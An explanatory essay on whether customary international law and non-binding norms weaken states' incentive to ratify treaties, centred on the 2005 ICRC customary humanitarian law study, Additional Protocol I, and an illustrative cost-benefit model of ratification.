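# Do customary and non-binding norms reduce states' incentive to ratify a binding treaty?

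## How treaties, custom and non-binding norms bind states

International law has no legislature, so states make its rules themselves. Treaties are written agreements that bind the states that join them. Customary law, or custom, is unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. It binds even states that never signed a treaty. Soft law is a loose name for declarations, codes and guidelines that create no legal obligation. One rule can exist in several of these forms at once. The ban on attacking civilians, for example, appears in a 1977 treaty and is also custom.

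A government deciding whether to join a treaty may therefore find that some of the treaty's rules already exist elsewhere. It might conclude that it would gain little by joining, or that it would have to change little to join. Lawyers put forward both views in 2005, when the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, published a study listing 161 customary rules. Which view is more plausible depends partly on how each kind of rule affects a state.

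### Joining a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), which states adopted in 1969 and which has been in force since 1980, sets out the rules for making treaties. Its basic principle is consent, which states usually give to large treaties in two steps. First, their representatives sign the text that negotiators have settled. Signature at this stage expresses a willingness to continue the process, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, but does not make the state a party. The state becomes a party when it ratifies the treaty by depositing a formal instrument accepting it. A state that did not sign can usually accede instead, which has the same legal effect, so "ratification" can refer to both. A state that has done neither is a non-party.

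In the eighteenth century, a monarch's agent could generally bind the state by signing a treaty, and ratification only confirmed that he had kept within his authority. *Treaty Signature* (Bradley 2011) describes how the American and French revolutions changed this by giving legislatures a part in treaty-making. For much of the nineteenth century, the United States reminded other governments that its signature was not a promise to ratify. Today many executives can sign alone but need their legislature's approval to ratify, so a state can help write a treaty, sign it and then go decades without ratifying it.

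Signature has one legal consequence under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. This duty is much smaller than compliance with the treaty, but how much smaller is uncertain, since Bradley finds almost no state practice and few judgments on the point. In one of those judgments, *Megalidis v Turkey* (1928), Turkey had seized a Greek national's property after signing a peace treaty but before the treaty took effect. An arbitral tribunal held the seizure invalid, though Turkey had become a party by the time of the decision. A signatory can probably carry on as before without breaching Article 18, but probably cannot destroy what the treaty is meant to preserve. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention but appears to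 accept Article 18 as custom, which makes it a small example of a non-party bound by a treaty's rule.

A state that objects to a few provisions of a treaty can often still join by attaching a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of those provisions for that state. It may do so unless the treaty forbids the reservation or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If another party accepts the reservation, neither state can hold the other to the original provision. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally treats a party as having accepted a reservation if it raises no objection within twelve months.

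A treaty enters into force on the conditions it sets, commonly a minimum number of ratifications. For a state that joins later, it normally takes effect when that state consents. Each party must then perform the treaty in good faith (Article 26 of the Vienna Convention) and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so (Article 27). A treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state without that state's consent (Article 34). However, Article 38 leaves room for a treaty's rule to bind non-parties as custom, so a government may not be able to avoid the rule by declining to ratify.

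### How custom forms, and who escapes it

According to the International Law Commission (2018), a body of legal experts that works for the UN General Assembly, establishing that a customary rule exists requires separate proof of two elements. One is a general practice among states. The other is *opinio juris*, a state's belief that it acts as it does because the law requires or permits it.

Practice includes what states say as well as what they do, so statutes, diplomatic notes and court decisions count along with the conduct of troops in the field. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be universal or last for a minimum time. The practice of specially affected states, meaning those the rule concerns most, gets particular attention. Identifying a rule on navigation, for example, requires looking at coastal states and the states whose flags ships fly. The Commission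 adds that "specially affected" does not refer to a state's power.

*Opinio juris* separates customary law from habit. Governments almost always roll out a red carpet for a visiting head of state, but none thinks the law requires it. Similarly, when a state obeys a treaty because it has ratified it, its conduct does not show that it believes custom imposes the same rule. The International Law Commission therefore gives particular weight to practice involving non-parties, and recognises that custom is harder to detect when nearly every state has joined the treaty.

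The ICRC had raised this difficulty before it began its study. In *International Humanitarian Law* (1995), a report to governments, it asked whether conduct under the almost universally ratified Geneva Conventions of 1949 could also form the basis of custom. It also said that the behaviour of the minority of states outside a newer, less widely ratified treaty could not by itself determine custom. Both points are reasonable, but they are in tension. The practice of non-parties is the clearest evidence of custom, but relying on it alone would let the states that stayed out decide what custom is.

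A treaty rule and a customary rule can come to have the same content in three ways. The treaty may write down existing custom, as when the parties to the 1948 Genocide Convention "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law. Treaty negotiations may settle a rule that was only emerging. Or states may adopt a new treaty rule so generally, and with such a sense of obligation, that it later becomes custom. The usual example is the 1907 Hague Regulations on land warfare.

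Courts do not readily find that a treaty rule has become custom. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany by the equidistance method, a rule in a 1958 convention that West Germany had signed but not ratified. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, refused to treat the rule as custom. The drafters had proposed it hesitantly and partly as an experiment, and several of the states that had followed it might have been applying the convention. Because West Germany had not ratified the convention, the rule did not bind it.

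Once a customary rule exists, it binds every state, with a narrow exception for the persistent objector. This is a state that objected while the rule was forming, made its objection clear to other states, and has maintained it since. Objecting after the rule has formed has no effect. A government can wait until it ratifies a treaty to enter a reservation, but it may have to object to an emerging custom years earlier, perhaps before anyone is sure that a rule is forming. A state also cannot escape a customary duty by withdrawing from a treaty that contains it, because the duty survives withdrawal under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention.

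### Soft law

Soft law has no agreed definition, and Thürer (2009), in *Soft Law*, calls the term a catchword. He uses it for non-binding rules that states or international organisations create and that still have some legal relevance. These include most UN General Assembly resolutions and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which European states, the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada agreed on principles for their relations. The Act is precise enough to be mistaken for a treaty, but the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, called it a moral commitment, and the participating states did not ratify it.

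Thürer gives several reasons why governments negotiate texts that bind nobody. A state keeps its freedom of action while gaining some idea of how others will behave, and if it departs from the text, condemnation tends to be slower and milder. Where technical knowledge is changing quickly, governments may not want to commit to legal duties they could soon regret. A non-binding text also lets the executive avoid a vote in parliament, which Thürer regards as a possible misuse. Still, he notes that states sometimes comply with soft law better than with binding rules, and that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has a committee to monitor its non-binding guidelines for multinational companies.

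Soft law can also have indirect legal effects. A state that has approved a norm cannot in good faith later claim that conduct under it is illegal. A resolution may serve as evidence of *opinio juris*, although according to the International Law Commission it cannot create custom unless practice supports it. A declaration may also lead to a treaty, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 did with the two human rights covenants of 1966.

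Whether a text is a treaty or soft law depends on what its authors intended, and their intent is not always obvious. The International Law Commission (2025) recorded six draft conclusions that its special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, had proposed on distinguishing the two. Fife (2026) then presented five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements that the Commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted. Sometimes negotiators leave the matter open on purpose. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 governments gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and left its legal nature to be settled later.

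### One duty in three forms

Take a duty to tell other states, within three days, about any laboratory accident that could spread disease across a border. A state has such an accident and keeps quiet. Its legal position depends on where the duty comes from. (Countermeasures, in the table, are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take in response to another state's breach.)

| | Treaty | Custom | Soft law |
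|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | States that have ratified | All states except persistent objectors | Nobody, as a matter of law |
| How can a state avoid the duty? | Stay outside, or enter a reservation if the treaty allows it | Object while the rule is forming, and keep objecting | Decline to follow the text |
| What can other states do about the silence? | Allege a breach, take countermeasures and, if the breach is material, suspend the treaty | Allege a breach and take countermeasures, if they can show that the rule exists | Criticise, or withdraw voluntary cooperation |

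The duty's content would probably differ across the three columns. Negotiators can write a three-day deadline into a treaty, name the office that receives the report and give inspectors a right to visit. They can put the same deadline in a declaration, but it would have no legal force. A customary rule with that deadline would be hard to establish, because states would have to report within three days, fairly uniformly, in the belief that the law set that limit. Practice could more easily support a general duty to warn others in good time. A non-party might then have to give a warning, but not meet the deadline or admit inspectors.

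### The Additional Protocols

Much of the argument about custom and ratification concerns two treaties of 1977, Additional Protocols I and II to the Geneva Conventions. The Conventions of 1949 deal mainly with people in enemy hands: the wounded, prisoners of war, and civilians under occupation. They contain only one article written for civil wars and little on how armies may fight, a subject on which the main treaty rules dated from 1907. The war in Vietnam, the wars of decolonisation and the civil war in Nigeria exposed these gaps. A diplomatic conference met in Geneva from 1974 to 1977 to fill them. Protocol I applies to international armed conflicts, including certain wars of national liberation. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, forbids attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and makes it easier for guerrilla fighters to qualify as combatants. Protocol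 II applies to internal conflicts between a government and organised armed groups that control territory. It protects civilians, detainees and medical staff, but leaves much of the conduct of the fighting unregulated. For example, it does not expressly prohibit attacks on civilian objects in general, a gap that the ICRC later said custom had closed.

### Why custom and soft law may differ

A parallel norm is a customary or soft-law rule that covers the same conduct as a treaty. It could reduce a state's incentive to ratify the treaty by already supplying some of its benefits (a substitution effect). It could also increase that incentive by already imposing some of the treaty's burdens, so that ratifying adds fewer new ones (a burden-lowering effect).

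Custom could raise or lower a state's incentive to ratify. A non-party already owes the customary duties and can already demand that others observe them, so for those rules ratification adds less to both its duties and its rights. Soft law imposes no legal duty, so a state that follows a declaration still takes on the treaty's full legal burden if it later ratifies. A declaration might make ratification easier by letting a government try a rule at low risk, but it might also provide enough cooperation and good reputation to make the treaty seem unnecessary.

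Evidence about custom and evidence about declarations need to be interpreted differently, because a government can choose a declaration instead of a treaty but cannot choose custom on its own. Governments sometimes choose declarations because they do not want a treaty. If a state endorses a declaration and then never ratifies a treaty, the declaration may have weakened its incentive to ratify, or the state may have been reluctant from the start.

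## Two opposite predictions about the Red Cross study

When the ICRC published its study of customary law in March 2005, about thirty states had still not joined the Additional Protocols. If the study was right, customary law already bound those states to many of the Protocols' rules. One of the study's editors thought this would make them more willing to ratify. A barrister who spoke at the London launch in April thought it might give them less reason to. Both men discussed the point in only a few sentences, and their predictions are less opposed than they seem.

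### How the ICRC carried out the study

The mandate for the study came largely from governments. In 1993 an international conference on war victims asked Switzerland to convene experts on improving compliance with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). The experts met in January 1995 and recommended a report on the customary rules for international and internal conflicts. That December the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, in which governments take part alongside Red Cross bodies, gave the task to the ICRC. Jean-Marie Henckaerts, an ICRC legal adviser, headed the project and edited the study with Louise Doswald-Beck. In *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, Henckaerts (2005) explains that the ICRC wanted to establish which rules bound states that had not ratified the treaties, and whether custom regulated internal conflicts in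 more detail than treaties did.

A steering committee of twelve law professors adopted a plan for the study in June 1996. Researchers in 47 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, reported on their own states' practice. Six other teams searched the records of international organisations, and the ICRC searched its archives on nearly 40 recent conflicts. In 1999 a group of academic and government experts reviewed the preliminary findings and pointed out practice that the researchers had missed. At the launch, recorded in Chatham House's *The Law of Armed Conflict* (2005), François Bugnion of the ICRC described the finished work as about 650 pages of rules and commentary with more than 4,400 pages of supporting practice.

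When the editors tested whether a practice was general, they did not reject a rule because of violations that the responsible state denied or excused, or that other states condemned. Armies attack civilians in many wars, for example, but governments hardly ever claim a right to do so, and the editors read their denials as support for the ban on such attacks. Without this approach they could have found few rules, since combatants break most of the law of war somewhere.

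The ICRC had counted 137 parties to Protocol I in 1995. By the time the study was published, Protocol I had 162 parties and Protocol II had 157. The editors treated wide ratification as only one indication of custom and checked whether non-parties behaved in the same way. This test excluded some widely ratified rules, such as the ban on anti-personnel landmines in the Ottawa Convention of 1997. More than 140 states had joined the convention, but the editors did not list the ban as custom because significant practice outside the convention contradicted it. Rule 81 of the study only requires those who use landmines to take particular care to minimise their indiscriminate effects.

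The study's treatment of *opinio juris* was more open to question. Henckaerts wrote in 2005 that dense practice generally contains *opinio juris* as well, so there is usually no need to prove it separately. The International Law Commission later called for separate proof of practice and *opinio juris*. After US government lawyers criticised the study's method, Henckaerts replied in *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2007) that the editors had analysed *opinio juris* for every rule, although the published commentaries do not usually set out the analysis.

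Daniel Bethlehem, the barrister at the launch, had already complained that he could not see inside the "black box". He directed the Lauterpacht Research Centre for International Law at Cambridge, and a few years earlier he had co-written a legal opinion on whether a single, largely uncontroversial principle of refugee law was custom. The analysis ran to 100 pages, and a number of states still balked at the exercise. The ICRC's first volume has about four pages for each rule, though the second adds some 27 pages of evidence for each.

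### What the editors found

The 161 rules cover whom and what armies may attack, which weapons they may use, how they must treat people in their power, and who is responsible for war crimes. Many resemble provisions of Protocol I, including the bans on indiscriminate attacks and on starving civilians as a method of warfare. Henckaerts concluded that states had accepted the Protocol's basic principles more widely than its ratification record suggests.

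The study's rules sometimes differ from Protocol I. The Protocol requires parties to take precautions against the effects of attacks "to the maximum extent feasible", but the matching customary rules, 23 and 24, omit the word "maximum". Bethlehem could see no clear reason for the omission. The editors also left out several of the Protocol's provisions because the practice of non-parties contradicted them.

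For internal conflicts, the study went well beyond the treaties. In his 2007 article, Henckaerts lists 13 rules that apply only in international conflicts, such as those on prisoner-of-war status, which leaves 148 for internal conflicts. (Maybee and Chakka give 147 in *Custom as a Source of International Humanitarian Law*.) The study's editors wrote that eight of the 148 "arguably" apply, because practice was less extensive, and asserted the other 140 without that qualification. Protocol II has only 15 substantive articles. A government fighting rebels may therefore have more obligations under custom than it would have under the treaty it has declined to ratify.

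A study cannot itself make a rule binding, so any rule the editors correctly identified as custom already bound non-parties before the study was published in March 2005. But publication could change what governments and courts believed about their legal position, and over time it seems to have done so. In *Assessing the authority of the ICRC customary IHL study*, Milanovic and Sivakumaran (2022) collected references to the study in state documents, judgments and other influential texts. They found that lawyers and courts increasingly accept a proposition as custom simply because it appears in the study. They saw some continuing discontent among governments but no concerted resistance.

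### The predictions

*ICRC Study on Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* (Henckaerts 2005), a short explanation for the ICRC's website, gives seven examples of how people could use the study. One is to persuade governments to ratify treaties. If certain rules are already custom, Henckaerts wrote, states "should be less hesitant to ratify treaties which contain the same rules". By this reasoning, a government that must already leave civilians' food supplies alone takes on no new duty when it promises to do so in a treaty.

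Another use on the same list is in tension with this one. Henckaerts noted that anyone could invoke the customary rules against every state, and that this would be particularly useful where a state had not ratified the Protocols. But if a non-party is already accountable under custom, its ratification matters less to everyone else. The ICRC and other governments would then have less need to press for ratification, even though they had a better argument for it.

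Bethlehem spoke at Chatham House, a London policy institute, on 18 April 2005. He saw good reasons for identifying custom and added some of his own, including that domestic courts may be able to apply custom directly where they cannot apply a treaty. He then named six dangers. Most concerned legal certainty, such as how to tell customary practice from treaty practice and whether custom is precise enough to support criminal convictions. One concerned ratification. He asked why a state outside the 1977 Protocols should ratify them if the relevant principles already operate as custom. Setting out customary rules that parallel a treaty, he said, might perversely "weaken rather than strengthen" the treaty's chances of becoming universal.

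He had in mind the non-parties to Protocol I, which then included India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Indonesia, Israel, Sri Lanka and the United States, and he observed that many of the non-parties had been at war in the previous thirty years. He also said that a state that objects to a treaty rule will still object when someone restates the rule as custom. Although he did not present it this way, this point counts against the ICRC's prediction, because such a state may dispute the custom rather than conclude that it has nothing to lose by ratifying.

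Still, Bethlehem raised the danger to ratification as a question and a possibility. He said he did not want to overstate his points and that the ICRC had mostly kept the risks low. Both predictions were conjectures in 2005, and neither Bethlehem nor Henckaerts named a state that had ratified, or declined to ratify, for the reason he gave.

MacLaren and Schwendimann presented both predictions later that year, in a footnote to *An Exercise in the Development of International Law*. They wrote that states will "presumably" be less hesitant to ratify a treaty that embodies custom, but that one can also argue that a non-party will have little incentive to ratify it. They did not choose between the two. In one sense both predictions could be right, because Henckaerts was talking about what a state would lose by ratifying and Bethlehem about what it would gain. A government might well have fewer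 objections to a treaty and also less reason to ratify it.

### How others took up the argument

The ICRC continued to ask states to ratify. In his foreword to the New Delhi proceedings, Vincent Nicod, who headed its delegation there, denied that treaty law had become less important and urged governments to join the Protocols and pass the laws needed to enforce them. Two decades after the study, in a submission covering June 2022 to April 2024, the ICRC made a similar case, arguing that states outside the treaties create doubt about what the common rules are, that this doubt leads to deaths in war, and that each new ratification adds protection. This partly answers Bethlehem, since ratification would then provide something that custom does not. But the benefit goes mostly to people caught up in wars and to the legal system as a whole, so a government that considers only its own advantage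 could accept the whole argument and still not ratify.

The New Delhi organisers also held a session on the study's relevance for ratification. The speaker was J. S. Verma, a former chief justice of India, which was not a party to Protocol I. According to Maybee and Chakka, he said little about whether custom would encourage or discourage ratification. He argued that strong national courts can give effect to international norms without waiting for ratification, and he described how the Indian Supreme Court had done so. In a 1997 judgment, the court drew on international instruments to define sexual harassment and declared its definition to be law until Parliament legislated, which Parliament had still not done more than eight years later. In an earlier case about a death in custody, the court held that compensation was available for a violation of fundamental rights. It cited in support a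 provision of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, even though India had entered a reservation to it.

Verma's cases suggest how substitution could work inside a country, although they concern human rights rather than the conduct of war, and he did not say that India had stayed outside any treaty because its courts were already applying the norms. If judges will apply a norm anyway, people who want its protection have less reason to campaign for ratification. But the same judgments reduce what the government gains by holding back. India's reservation on compensation, for instance, did not stop its own court from relying on the provision. An official who sees this may decide the reservation is no longer worth keeping, which is closer to what Henckaerts expected.

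### A model of the decision

None of these lawyers put the argument as a formula, but a simple one helps show when each prediction would hold. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up.

Suppose a state ratifies a treaty if

B − C − K > 0

where B is the benefit of joining, C is the cost of the treaty's obligations, and K is the cost of the ratification process itself, such as legal review and parliamentary time. Now suppose that a parallel norm already supplies a share *s* of the benefit and imposes a share *t* of the cost. The state has these whether or not it ratifies, so they drop out of the decision. It will ratify only if

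(1 − s)B − (1 − t)C − K > 0

The norm has reduced the benefit of ratifying by *s*B, which is the substitution effect. It has also reduced the cost by *t*C, which is the burden-lowering effect described earlier, since the model counts burdens as costs. K stays the same, because a state has to go through the whole process however little the treaty adds. The incentive to ratify therefore falls exactly when *s*B is greater than *t*C.

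| Case | B | C | K | s | t | Net value without the norm | Net value with the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom deters ratification | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +2 | −0.4 |
| Custom encourages ratification | 10 | 12 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −3 | +4.6 |
| Soft law deters ratification | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 | +2 | −1 |

Bethlehem predicts that custom deters ratification by a state that liked the treaty and would otherwise have joined. Custom already gives this state 6 of the treaty's 10 units of benefit and imposes 3.6 of its 6 units of cost. Ratifying would add the remaining 4 units of benefit and 2.4 units of cost. That gain of 1.6 doesn't cover the 2 units of trouble involved in ratifying, so the state would end up 0.4 units worse off (4 − 2.4 − 2 = −0.4).

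In the case where custom encourages ratification, the state had stayed out because the treaty's obligations were too burdensome. Custom already imposes 9.6 of the 12 units of obligation but supplies only 2 units of the benefit. The net gain from ratifying is then 8 − 2.4 − 1 = 4.6, so the state joins, as Henckaerts predicted.

In this model, *t* must be larger than *s* for custom to make a state join when it would otherwise have stayed out. If the shares are equal, the new test is (1 − s)(B − C) − K > 0. Custom has shrunk the gap between benefit and cost, so a gap that was too small to cover K before is still too small. If *t* is below *s*, the gap is even smaller. Bethlehem's prediction has no such requirement, as the example with equal shares shows.

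It is hard to say in general whether *t* is likely to exceed *s*. The two shares will tend to stay close together because custom brings rights along with duties. The share of cost, *t*, could be larger if most of the remaining benefit comes only with membership, such as a reputation for having joined. It could be smaller if the treaty's most burdensome provisions never became custom, so *t* may be low for a state that stayed outside Protocol I because of such provisions.

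If a treaty contains nothing beyond custom, both shares equal 1 and the only remaining term is −K. No state in the model would ratify such a treaty, however much it approved of the contents. Henckaerts would be right that a state had nothing to fear from ratifying, and Bethlehem would also be right that it had nothing to gain. Protocol II is probably closer to this case than Protocol I, because custom covers many of its provisions and goes beyond them. Yet states did join the Genocide Convention, which wrote down existing custom. Either ratification gives them benefits that custom cannot, or they do not make the decision as the model assumes.

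If soft law imposes no cost, *t* is zero and the test becomes (1 − s)B − C − K > 0, so a declaration can only reduce the incentive to ratify or leave it unchanged. In the soft-law case in the table, the declaration already supplies 3 of the 10 units of benefit, perhaps because other governments have started to share information voluntarily. As a result, the state stays out of a treaty it would otherwise have joined.

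The result changes if the declaration alters B, C or K. Suppose the government follows the declaration by setting up a reporting office that the treaty would also have required. C, the cost of the treaty's obligations, falls from 6 to 4, the net value becomes 7 − 4 − 2 = +1, and the state ratifies. A declaration could also raise B, if governments that endorsed it would be embarrassed to refuse the treaty, or lower K, if a legislature has already debated the same rules. So anyone who believes that soft law leads to treaties must believe that it does one of these things.

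### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is that B depends on who else ratifies. A treaty gives a state rights only against other parties. In 2005 neither India nor Pakistan had joined Protocol I, so India would have gained no treaty claim against Pakistan by ratifying alone. For example, a state with B at 10, C at 6 and K at 2 has a net value of +2. If 3 units of B depend on a neighbour's membership and the neighbour stays out because of custom, B falls to 7 and the net value falls to −1, even if custom supplies none of those 3 units itself. One state's ratification can also make ratifying more worthwhile for the next. A small change in one government's incentive could therefore have a large effect on the total number of parties, or none, depending on which government it is.

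The model also treats *s* and *t* as known, but in practice they depend on what a government believes. A government that rejects the ICRC's list, or thinks it has persistently objected to a rule, will act as if both were zero, and neither prediction will apply to it. For governments that defer to the study, the values may have risen since 2005 as its authority grew, without any change in the underlying law. If a government expects to be able to ignore a customary duty safely, that duty does little to reduce the extra burden of a treaty with inspectors.

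Ratification affects different parts of a government differently. The army may bear most of C, while ministers bear K when they take the treaty through parliament and perhaps get most of the credit that makes up B. Showing the army that it is already bound may remove its objections without giving any minister a reason to spend time on the treaty. A state can also sometimes reduce C without custom, by ratifying with a reservation to some of the treaty's provisions.

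Bethlehem also warned that states might see deriving custom from treaties they had not joined as a way around the requirement of consent. This danger falls outside the calculation. A government that took this view might start objecting to the customary rules and trust the treaty's sponsors less the next time they asked it to sign something, so it would probably be neither reassured nor complacent.

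## What ratifying Protocol I adds when custom already binds a state

The strength of the substitution effect depends on how much of Protocol I is already custom. The ICRC study does not measure this overlap exactly because, as Henckaerts noted, its editors did not try to determine the customary status of every treaty rule. They rejected some of the Protocol's provisions and did not examine others.

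Fausto Pocar, a judge at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, concluded in *To What Extent Is Protocol I Customary International Law* that most of the Protocol essentially reflects custom. Its bans on perfidy and on ordering that there be no survivors, for example, follow the Hague Regulations of 1907. Other provisions spell out what an accepted principle already implies. Pocar counted the precautions an attacker must take among these, since they follow from the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm. On this view, what a non-party gains or loses by ratifying comes mainly from a fairly short list of new rules.

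### The provisions that the study rejected

In his 2007 reply to American criticism, Henckaerts gave four examples of provisions that the editors had not found to be customary.

One addition is the presumption of civilian status. Under Article 50(1), soldiers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The study found only a customary duty to assess the situation carefully. Suppose a patrol sees a man digging beside a road at night and cannot tell whether he is laying a mine or clearing a drain. A party's soldiers must treat him as a civilian if they are still in doubt. A non-party's soldiers must look carefully, but the study's rule is less clear about what they must do if they remain unsure.

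This difference has probably narrowed since 2005. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), lawyers now generally accept that some such presumption exists in custom, and the United States adopted one in its latest military manual after rejecting it in the previous edition. States still disagree about what the presumption requires. One party to the Protocol declared when it ratified that the rule applies only where "substantial doubt" remains, and another state weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. A party that reads Article 50(1) this way may owe little more than a non-party.

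The gap is wider for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. They can be military objectives, for instance if they supply electricity to an arms factory. ICRC's *Works and installations containing dangerous forces* explains that even then, Article 56 forbids an attack that may release the water or radiation and cause losses among civilians, except in certain specified circumstances. In *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) state the customary rule as a duty to take "particular care" to avoid such a release. A non-party's air force could therefore bomb a dam that Article 56 would protect, if the dam was a military objective, the pilots took that care and the expected harm to civilians was not excessive.

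Article 44(3) concerns fighters who do not wear uniforms. Combatants must normally distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack. The Protocol relaxes this duty where the nature of the fighting makes it impossible, as it may for guerrillas under occupation. Such a fighter remains a combatant if he carries his weapon openly during the engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for it. If captured, he is a prisoner of war, and his captors cannot prosecute him merely for fighting. According to the ICRC, custom does not extend combatant status to fighters who rely on this exception. For states outside the Protocol, *Conduct of nuclear hostilities* instead applies Article 1 of the Hague Regulations, which requires militias to wear a fixed emblem recognisable at a distance.

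The last of the four provisions, Article 51(6), bans reprisals against civilians. A reprisal is a normally unlawful act that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. Where custom still permits reprisals, it sets conditions. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* lists several, including that the government authorise the reprisals and end them once the enemy complies. Under the Protocol, a government whose cities are being bombed may not bomb the enemy's civilians in reply, even if it meets all the conditions.

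In its *Kupreškić* judgment of January 2000, a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal had already held that custom contained this ban, though the study's editors thought it did not. The chamber relied on military manuals, a 1970 General Assembly resolution and the Protocol's many ratifications. It added that in fifty years of wars states had not normally claimed a right to take reprisals against enemy civilians in the combat area. Pocar thought the dominant view was probably still that custom did not contain the ban. A non-party will therefore get different answers from the tribunal and the ICRC on whether it may threaten reprisals.

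The editors left these provisions of the Protocol off their list of customary rules because non-parties had resisted them, so the rules that bind only by treaty tend to be the ones non-parties most disliked. Henckaerts remarked that many people would probably think the study had given this resistance too much weight. If the editors had given it less, the list would have included more of the Protocol, and non-parties would have had more reason to dispute the list.

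### The provisions that the study did not examine

Article 1(4) classifies wars against colonial domination, alien occupation and racist regimes as international conflicts when a people fights them in exercise of its right of self-determination. Henckaerts listed it among the provisions the study did not address. This could be the Protocol's most burdensome article for a government fighting a separatist movement. The government can try captured rebels for taking up arms in an internal conflict, but in an international one it has to give prisoner-of-war status to those who qualify.

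The Protocol also lets such a movement bring the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol into effect for its conflict. Under Article 96(3), it does this by sending the Swiss government, which keeps the treaty's records, a declaration that it will apply them. This works only if the government it is fighting is a party to the Protocol, so the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, could not use the procedure until Morocco ratified in 2011. Polisario made its declaration in 2015, and Morocco protested.

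Article 36 is less of a threat. It requires a party that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. A non-party must already refrain from using unlawful weapons, and it can hardly be sure of doing so without checking them, so the article mostly turns a sensible practice into a formal duty. That duty would be a burden for a state that buys many weapons and employs few military lawyers.

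The study also did not cover Article 45, which presumes that certain captured fighters are prisoners of war until a tribunal decides otherwise, or Articles 61 to 67 on civil defence. The civil defence articles protect rescue workers and firefighters and give them a common emblem, a blue triangle on an orange square. The emblem is useful only if enemy soldiers recognise it and know what it requires, and states can arrange this more easily by treaty than through the gradual growth of custom.

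### Details and procedures

The Protocol is also more detailed than custom on the subjects that both cover. Henckaerts compared the Protocol's five articles on distinguishing civilians from military targets with the International Court of Justice's 1996 description of that distinction as a "cardinal" principle. The five articles are more useful to an army that needs instructions for its pilots.

Some governments may see the detail as a drawback. Pocar pointed out that when a state ratifies, the law of treaties governs how others interpret its obligations, and that some states may have held back for this reason. Under that law, the parties' later practice in applying the treaty can count as evidence of what it means. Article 52 allows attacks on objects whose destruction offers a "definite military advantage". A non-party may accept a very similar rule as custom but not want to argue about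 the word "definite" under rules that give weight to the other parties' practice. Ratifying could therefore change a state's position even where the treaty rule and the customary rule have the same wording.

The Protocol also provides for an international fact-finding commission of fifteen members (Article 90). It can investigate alleged serious violations, but only between states that have accepted its competence in a separate declaration, unless the parties to a conflict agree to an inquiry. Ratification alone therefore does not commit a government to being investigated. The commission was established in 1991 but did not carry out its first investigation until 2017, after an explosion killed a paramedic with an international monitoring mission in eastern Ukraine. It acted by agreement with the organisation that ran the mission, not under the Article 90 procedure. So far the commission has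 given states little reason to join the Protocol or to avoid it. Only parties have the right to propose amendments or ask for a meeting about the treaty's general problems.

### Leaving a treaty

A party can also withdraw from a treaty. Lithuania withdrew from the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention on landmines in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five countries border Russia, and their governments said the Russian threat had grown. Finland and Poland had joined the landmine ban only in 2012.

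These withdrawals had a legal effect because the bans existed only in treaties. Once the five governments had left the Ottawa Convention, they could lay mines again, subject to the weaker rules that still applied.

Withdrawing from Protocol I would have a much smaller effect, because the customary ban on attacking civilians would still apply. The state would be free only of what ratification had added, such as the stricter protection of dams. In this sense, accepting Article 56 by treaty is less risky for a government than having it become custom, because the government can withdraw from the treaty if the rule turns out badly but cannot withdraw from custom.

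The right to leave is nevertheless weakest during a war, when a government is most likely to want it. Under Article 99 of the Protocol, a withdrawal takes effect after a year, but a state that is then at war remains a party until the conflict has ended and it has released the people whom the treaties protect. Withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention takes six months, but it too cannot take effect during a war, so Ukraine, unlike its neighbours, could not withdraw in 2025. It instead announced that it was suspending the convention, and several other parties objected. A government that can foresee needing to break Article 56 in a desperate war would have to leave the Protocol well before that war began.

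### When governments dispute the custom

So far the comparison has mostly assumed that the study's list is correct. In November 2006 John Bellinger, the legal adviser at the US State Department, and William Haynes, the general counsel of the Defense Department, wrote to the president of the ICRC that their government could not accept the list as correct without further analysis. *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross* (Bellinger and Haynes 2007) agreed that a significant number of the rules applied in international conflicts, as treaty law or as custom. But it objected to how the editors had established many of the others, and especially to the conclusion that much of the Additional Protocols bound states that had declined to join them.

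Their main complaint was that the editors had relied too heavily on military manuals and General Assembly resolutions and too little on what armies did in combat. A state may vote for a resolution for diplomatic reasons, and its manual often just repeats the treaties it has joined. Henckaerts replied that one manual can stand for many precedents, because it shows what an army trains its soldiers to do and what they do most of the time. He also said that no resolution had been the deciding evidence for a rule, and that the editors had given no weight to statements by non-governmental organisations.

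This answers the criticism that manuals are weak evidence better than the criticism that they merely repeat treaties. Bellinger and Haynes counted seven manuals in the study's evidence for Rule 31, which protects humanitarian relief workers, and all seven came from parties to the Protocol.

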